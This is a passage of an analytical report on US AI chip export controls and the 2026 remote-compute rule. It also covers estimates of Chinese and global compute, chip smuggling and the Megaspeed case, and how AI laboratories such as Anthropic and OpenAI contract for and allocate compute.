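The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. The bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users. It will review applications case by case, considering each country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. The Commerce secretary can add more countries.

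Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need this licence, but the exporter must report the chips' recipient, product, quantity, TPP and destination each month. If an American company owned a Malaysian version of the campus, it could import its racks without a licence, while a Malaysian owner would have to apply. But WilmerHale notes that the limit on renting compute has no exception for American operators. Both owners would need permission to rent two Rubin racks to a Chinese tenant.

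The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, which Holland & Knight describes as a licence requirement with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) links these terms to a July 2026 rule that gave the country more favourable treatment, and reports that officials will presume approval when a licence is needed. The developers of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi therefore have much better prospects than a buyer in China, though American officials still decide whom to preapprove.

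Chips already on their way when the rule took effect could travel under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days.

### Foundries and packagers

A Chinese firm might also design its own accelerator and order it from TSMC through a company in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips. They could overcome this presumption if the customer was a trusted designer, or if a trusted foundry or packager confirmed that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit.

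The November rule removes the second option for designers if they or their owners are based in the restricted countries, other countries already subject to a licence requirement, or the five newly added countries. These designers generally need "approved" or "authorized" status instead. Foundries and packagers also need a licence to send a restricted data-centre chip anywhere if its designer has neither status.

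The rules affect some companies with no link to China. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't become "authorized", so their advanced chips face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them individually. TSMC therefore can't sell its wafers to every designer who will pay.

### Equipment and memory

Restrictions on finished chips would achieve less if China could make equally good ones. Since October 2022 the United States has therefore also required licences for equipment and American expertise that would help China make advanced chips. But American companies don't make every important machine, so the US government has needed allies to impose similar controls.

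The Netherlands has the most influence because of ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography. It has not allowed exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, and since 2023 it has also required export licences for the more advanced models of ASML's older type of machine. Japan, home to Tokyo Electron and Nikon, began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The American equipment rules of October 2023 were apparently meant to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, according to Mondaq.

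The United States can also act without an ally's agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended US control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

The same rule requires a licence to send HBM to China. It covers memory that delivers more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, including every HBM stack then in production. SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea, but with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule applies to them. Morrison Foerster notes that the November limit on renting compute doesn't cover HBM that isn't packaged with a processor, since memory can't compute anything by itself.

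Both Korean companies also have memory factories in China and need American permission to bring in equipment. They once had open-ended permission, but for 2026 they received a one-year licence, which lets Washington reconsider every year.

Taiwan also has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to a list of organisations that Taiwanese companies can supply only with a permit. An order for TSMC's most advanced chips can therefore need approval from both the Taiwanese and US governments.

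### How officials decide on a licence

The exporter applies online, naming the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau normally sends the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for information. An existing data centre that needs a licence by 17 February has little time to spare.

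The starting presumption often matters more than the details of an application:

| Transaction | How officials review it |
|---|---|
| Most advanced chips for China or other embargoed countries, or for their companies abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Chips up to about H200 level for China or Macau | Case by case, with conditions |
| Renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to those countries' companies | Case by case |
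| Chips for the five new countries | Case by case |
| Chips for the UAE and most other countries that need a licence | Presumption of approval |

Case-by-case review gives officials wide discretion, and they can attach conditions to a licence, such as inspections, customer checks or a ban on resale. A different committee, drawn from several departments, decides who goes on the Entity List.

Politicians set the presumptions and can change them quickly, as they did with the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*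 (Johnson, 2026) notes that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, whose customer Megaspeed was under scrutiny over chips that may have gone to China.

### The arguments over the November rule

The bureau calls its limit on rented compute a "logical extension" of existing controls. A company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns, so it makes little sense to forbid only sales. Chinese companies were clearly renting chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. His figures were spoken estimates and don't show how much of the capacity ran advanced accelerators.

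The bureau may not have the legal power to regulate rentals. It used to advise that computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. It is hard to see why the bureau wanted the bill if it already had the power. Its case is stronger for new exports, which it has long controlled according to their use, than for chips that have been abroad for years.

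Chip sellers worry about lost customers as well as paperwork. When the Diffusion Rule came out, Nvidia argued that it would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objected in March to a bill that would require new security mechanisms on chips, warning that untested features could undermine trust in American products. The November rule also gives foreign buyers a reason for doubt, because it puts new conditions on chips they have already paid for. Still, while accelerators are scarce, Nvidia can probably find other buyers for most of the chips it can't send to Malaysia.

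Host countries have reason to complain about the exemption for American companies. A Brazilian or Thai cloud company must now wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need. Malaysian companies need licences too, even though Malaysia had already tried to address American concerns. From July 2025 it required permits for anyone sending American AI chips onward. The Vanguard USA reports that, just before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister also announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

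Others want tighter controls. The bureau will consider large rentals to Chinese companies case by case, rather than presuming denial as it does for most direct sales. It also has to trust that a cluster exempted for ranking videos isn't also training a language model, which is hard to check from Washington. And the rule applies to exports and foreign data centres, so it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting accelerators inside the United States. The developer of the Texas campus could apparently rent a Chinese company far more than 85 Rubin GPUs without applying for this licence, unless another restriction covered that customer.

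## What export controls have achieved

American export controls apply in many countries, but their main purpose is to hold back AI in China. They have almost certainly left Chinese companies with less compute than they wanted to buy. Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so whether the controls have worked depends on what they were supposed to achieve.

### Three possible aims

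| Aim | What analysts can measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute in China | Chips that Chinese companies import, make, smuggle or rent | Smugglers keep no public records, and cloud companies publish no figures |
| A wider gap between Chinese and American models | How many months a Chinese model takes to match an American one on the same tests | Nobody can observe the gap that would exist without controls |
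| Slower military use | Purchase notices and published research | Armed forces keep most of this work secret |

The military aim is harder to test than the other two, partly because a military project may need few chips. A project that used 2,000 H100-equivalents would take about 0.1 per cent of China's stock, and its managers could probably get them even if controls halved that stock.

### China's share of the world's compute

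Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9 per cent of the world's compute. By then, indictments and investigative reports pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled or missing H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic stock at about 1.2 million, to which Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling adds 660,000. The median is also about 3 per cent of the world's compute, so the world total was roughly 22 million. Epoch AI's low and high smuggling estimates would put China's share at 7 or 13 per cent, but the real uncertainty is wider because nobody knows the legal and domestic figures exactly either.

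ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total, based on two separate estimates. The first adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second estimates how much compute Chinese AI companies need, and comes to about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare results until both had finished, but the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be luck.

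American companies are adding compute much faster than China is. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much compute as China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's best-known accelerators. SMIC makes their dies without EUV machines.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary a lot. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend range. A 910C has two dies and about 80 per cent of an H100's speed. If every die went into a 910C, the plan would yield about 630,000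 H100-equivalents in a year, less than a third of Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter.

Huawei's early production depended on a stockpile of dies from TSMC. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected this stockpile to run out within nine months but thought SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it. In its baseline forecast, Ascend would get at most 20,000 wafers a month, out of a total advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated at 45,000.

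These figures suggest that wafers are not the main limit on Huawei's output. If 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer and only 40 per cent of them work, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 7.7 million good dies a year, nearly five times Huawei's reported plan. Either SemiAnalysis was too optimistic about SMIC, or Huawei is short of something else.

HBM is the most likely bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Each 910C uses about eight stacks, so 800,000 of them would need 6.4 million, three times as many as the one-gigawatt Rubin campus. Chinese buyers have needed an American licence for HBM since December 2024, and China's own memory makers are new to producing it. Huawei may have large stocks of imported memory, but outsiders can't check how much is left. Chinese memory makers also need foreign machines to expand.

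### Why lawful sales are a poor test

China's stock of AI compute would have grown by almost half if Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip that American officials approved. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The estimate of China's growth treats the H200 as equal in speed to the H100, as Epoch AI's measure does.

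Only some of the chips seem to have arrived. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the licensing records mark several large orders as "not shipped". Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of quarterly revenue from licensed sales to China, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

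Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Officials then reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers were reportedly blocking H200 shipments, although Beijing later let selected companies import some. Low sales of these chips in China may therefore reflect Chinese policy as much as American policy.

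The approvals also complicate the claim that Washington was denying chips to China's armed forces. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approvals, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on the list doesn't show that the armed forces would have used the chips.

### Smuggled chips and the people who look for them

Jensen Huang used to say there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Kessler told lawmakers in 2025 that smuggling was "a fact", according to Quartz. But on 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

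The amount smuggled is much less certain. Researchers at the think-tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. They calculated a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024 from the quantities some sellers claimed to have, but warned that the data were probably unreliable. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

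Epoch AI later estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in total by the end of 2025. The low end is close to the total from indictments and press investigations, and the rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling.

Trade statistics allow a partial check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, at $40,000 per accelerator, it would represent about 80,000 accelerators. But customs agencies often record the same trade differently, and not every server contains accelerators, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling.

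American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, allegedly involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At $30,000 each, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips would be worth about $20 billion, so the known cases may cover only a small part of the trade. As recently as 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security reportedly had only one overseas export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

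### Compute that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies may get more compute by renting it from American cloud providers than by smuggling chips. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Large American cloud providers own about 16 million, and the high figure is everything left after American AI laboratories have taken their share. Chinese companies are very unlikely to rent all of that, but even the low figure matches Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

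The November 2026 limit on renting compute abroad had some effect almost at once. The Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips overseas, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, that would have rented about 4,300 chips for a year. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. It is too early to tell whether these customers will get licences, find other suppliers or go without.

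### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within a few years. Bloomberg found that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At $40,000 each, that would be about 115,000 accelerators, enough to noticeably change the smuggling total if most of them had reached China.

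The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) have published the basic timeline. Commerce began investigating possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

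On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), but did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Alibaba owns one of the seven companies and calls its inclusion a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

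Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of 11 November neither it nor Nvidia was known to face charges. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

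There are also two accounts of why the Commerce inquiry stopped. The New York Times reported that it stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce paused it because the Justice Department asked. Both accounts could be true. House Democrats have asked Commerce for its records.

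Separately, according to the New York Times, American intelligence believed that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang, with whom she had a relationship. Jensen Huang says he didn't believe she was a spy and doesn't think he gave her sensitive information. Beijing calls the allegation "groundless". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that American officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion.

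Singapore's police instead investigated possible false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. The board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang told two House committees on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel contradicted parts of his testimony the next day, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen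 Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Congress is also investigating the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to give an interview on 17 December, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan more hearings.

The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be, even though diversion hasn't been proven. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 but didn't put the company on the Entity List until late 2026. An accelerator bought soon after the inquiry opened could have been in use for two years before the listing.

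### How far behind Chinese models are

Critics of the controls point to how quickly Chinese developers catch up. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading American models by about four months on Epoch AI's general measure of capability and by four to seven months on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. Senators who want tighter controls cite estimates of six to nine months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

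A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose that a model's capability depended only on the compute used to train it. If leading training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, a developer that is *L* months behind uses less compute than the leader by a factor of

*g*^(*L*/12)

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to 1.7 times less compute, and a seven-month lag to 2.6 times less. Yet five American cloud companies own about 71 per cent of the world's compute, roughly eight times China's 9 per cent. If training runs differed by the same factor, the lag would be more than 15 months by the same calculation.

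Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers rent chips abroad, learn from published methods and, according to their American competitors, train on the outputs of American models. A country can also put much of its compute into a few large training runs, while American companies use much of theirs to serve customers.

Supporters of the controls reply that the lag might be close to zero without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Benchmarks also don't measure all the harm from a compute shortage, because a company can train one excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for millions of users or to test many new ideas.

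A short lag is good evidence that the controls haven't stopped China from building capable models, but much weaker evidence that they have had no effect, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. There is a stronger case that the controls have limited how widely Chinese companies can use their models.

### Whether controls hasten self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang has long argued that strict controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors, though he told the House committees that there must be "boundaries". When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, they buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its products. These sales give Huawei money to improve its chips, and it may later sell them abroad, where Washington would have no say over who uses them.

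Supporters answer that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Beijing set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, eight years before the first big American controls on AI chips. It also discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington agreed to allow them, so more American sales would probably not have changed its plans.

The controls have probably still sped up China's effort to replace American chips, since they gave Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. So far the replacement is small. Even on the most generous reading, Huawei's 2026 plan amounts to 630,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the 3.4 million American chips that suppliers asked to send to China in six months. Some of those requests were surely inflated, but the shortfall is still large. The controls may have reduced Chinese compute today while making China's chip industry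 stronger in the 2030s. How strong that industry becomes depends largely on the Dutch, Japanese and American controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Chips that report their location

Inspectors can't visit every data centre, so some lawmakers want exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would require this, but the semiconductor industry's trade group opposes it.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

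*d* = 300 × *t* / 2

where *d* is in kilometres and *t* is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, from which an answer would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A quick reply to the location test can confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but a slow reply can't prove that the chip is in China, because a busy network can also delay replies from a chip at its approved site. The method also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who copied it could reply from another machine. If a chip stops replying, inspectors at least know where to look first.

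Nvidia has taken some steps to track its chips without a law requiring it to. It has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, and says it will start requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. The requirement should help most with new sales. It will do little about chips already in China whose owners have no reason to install the software.

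Tracking could also put off honest buyers. Chinese regulators cited the American tracking proposals when they questioned Nvidia about the H20, and other governments may dislike having an American company monitor their data centres. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. An accelerator can stay in its approved rack in Malaysia while training a model for a company in Shenzhen, and only the data centre's operator is likely to know who the customer is.

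## Dividing the finished compute among companies and uses

Once the one-gigawatt campus is running, its owner has to divide the compute among customers and its own projects. AI laboratories that rent this compute often have to sign contracts for it a year or more before they need it.

### Who owns the accelerators

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who bought them:

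| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 9 million | about 46% |
| Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | about 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | about 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3 million | about 17% |

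The figures for the four other hyperscalers and for everyone else come from subtracting the better-documented owners' compute from the total. The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, so Epoch AI estimates it. Nvidia has said that its largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capex. For Google's own TPUs, its 90 per cent confidence interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are few. It also counts a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows for a delay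 of one or two quarters and concludes that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

Compute is distributed differently by location than by ownership, because American companies run many data centres abroad. In May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China hosted 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. China's share is higher here than in the table, probably because the two datasets cover different dates and chips.

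### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers used in December 2025, wherever it came from.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
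| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that may have been running. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses of AI, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

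The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The estimates for Google and Meta are much weaker. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but not how it divides the rest between DeepMind and products such as search. So although Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI.

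### How a laboratory rents compute

A laboratory usually reserves capacity for several years and promises a minimum payment. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, both the compute and the payments are delayed.

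The price depends on the hardware and on who carries the risk. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a six-year deal for 460 megawatts from the neocloud Nscale, reportedly worth $45 billion. That is about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, well above the $10–12 billion that Thomas estimates for AI data centres in general. Nscale will install new Rubin racks, which may explain part of the difference.

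Suppliers also tie sales of capacity to share deals. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its November listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

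Google and Amazon can offer their own chips, so a laboratory that uses them doesn't have to compete for Nvidia's. But both also sell AI models, so Anthropic depends on its competitors. The company has written software that spreads its work across chips from four makers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it also leases computing capacity while outside partners provide the site, power and staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

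The next table shows the main arrangements. Most of the Anthropic terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the OpenAI terms come from 2025 announcements and press reports. OpenAI has not published its contracts, so it is harder to tell what it must pay for.

| User and supplier | Stated size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from Microsoft | $250 billion | contracted, according to Microsoft |
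| OpenAI, from Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly $300 billion | signed, but terms unpublished |
| OpenAI, from AMD | 6 gigawatts | signed, with delivery in stages |
| OpenAI, from Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip design | a term sheet when announced |
| Anthropic, from Broadcom | $161.2 billion of TPU leases | binding except on default |
| Anthropic, from Google | at least $121.3 billion | minimum owed regardless of use |
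| Anthropic, from Google and other TPU providers, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | an estimate that depends on delivery |
| Anthropic, from Amazon | at least $110 billion | minimum owed regardless of use |
| Anthropic, from Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | minimum owed regardless of use |
| Anthropic, from SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
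| Anthropic, from Nscale and Lambda | about $86 billion | mostly binding if they deliver on time |
| Google | its own data centres, plus some capacity from SpaceX | mostly under its own control |
| Meta | its own data centres, plus up to $14.2 billion from CoreWeave and deals with Google and Oracle | cloud contracts signed |
| xAI | its own Colossus sites, with a target of 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 | the expansion is only a target |

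Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, Observer reports, with payments running to 2045, and it largely can't back out of them. Anthropic signed for 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, according to a count by The Information cited in ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). That is nearly eight times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but most of it does not exist yet.

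### Experiments, training runs and customers

A laboratory has to divide its chips between developing its next model and serving people who use the current one. The final training run of a large model needs many linked chips for weeks or months. Customers need prompt responses and tend to use the model at the same hours. Experiments are mostly smaller than the final run and can wait, so a laboratory can run some of them at night on chips that serve customers during the day.

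Anthropic's share-offering documents provide the most detailed public breakdown. They list costs rather than numbers of chips, and Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of the split.

| Anthropic's compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
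| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If its final training runs still took less than a quarter of research compute, as Ostrovsky found for an earlier period, they used less than an eighth of its total compute.

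AI agents use a lot of compute, and they can raise the share used for research as well as the share used to serve customers. Anthropic uses Claude heavily in its own work, and an agent that writes code for its researchers counts as internal use. OpenAI's figures are consistent with agents shifting compute towards customers, but Anthropic's share of compute used for paying customers fell between the two half-years, even though its revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic now earns much more revenue per dollar of serving cost, partly because its models run more efficiently.

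Anthropic has told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute. It still spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, so the shortage was partly its own choice. Moving a tenth of that $5.93 billion to paying customers could have given them about 25 per cent more compute, but Anthropic might have had a worse model to sell the following year.

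### Anthropic's first quarter of 2026

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how fast demand will grow. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold in the first quarter, annualised. An annualised rate assumes that the quarter's growth repeats four times:

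annualised growth = *q*⁴

where *q* is the growth factor over one quarter. Tenfold annual growth means that demand multiplies by 1.78 in a quarter, while 80-fold growth means that it roughly triples. If Anthropic had exactly the capacity its plan required, and each user needed as much compute as before, it could have met only about 60 per cent of demand by the end of March. The revenue figures in Epoch AI's newsletter, $9 billion a year rising to $30 billion, imply even faster growth of about 120-fold.

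The simplest way customers notice such a shortage is through a rate limit, which caps how much each person can use in a given period. Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude Code in August 2025 and was still short of compute at the end of that year. Companies can also ration use through prices. Anthropic announced that from June 2026 automated programs would draw on a separate allowance at full list prices, while people typing to Claude themselves would keep their ordinary subscriptions. This makes agents more expensive to run without raising prices for most chatbot users.

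A shortage can also delay a release. In February 2025 OpenAI initially limited GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, the company was "out of GPUs".

Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It also bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, nearly as much as it had spent on all its compute in the second quarter. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that purchase turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the roughly 30 per cent rise in hourly GPU prices by May.

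But planning for 80-fold growth would have been a mistake. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, which annualises to less than fivefold growth. The lack of compute may explain some of that slowdown. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

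### How many agents one gigawatt can run

Laboratories don't publish how much compute their agents use, so any answer depends on assumptions. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of about three-quarters of a word. For each token, it does roughly two operations for every parameter (learned number) that it uses. The number of agents a site can run at once is then

*A* = *F* × *u* / (2 × *M* × *w* × (1 + *r*))

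with these values for the one-gigawatt campus:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | Peak operations per second | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 256,000 Rubin GPUs at Nvidia's eight-bit training speed |
| *u* | Share of the peak that the chips achieve | 10% | assumption |
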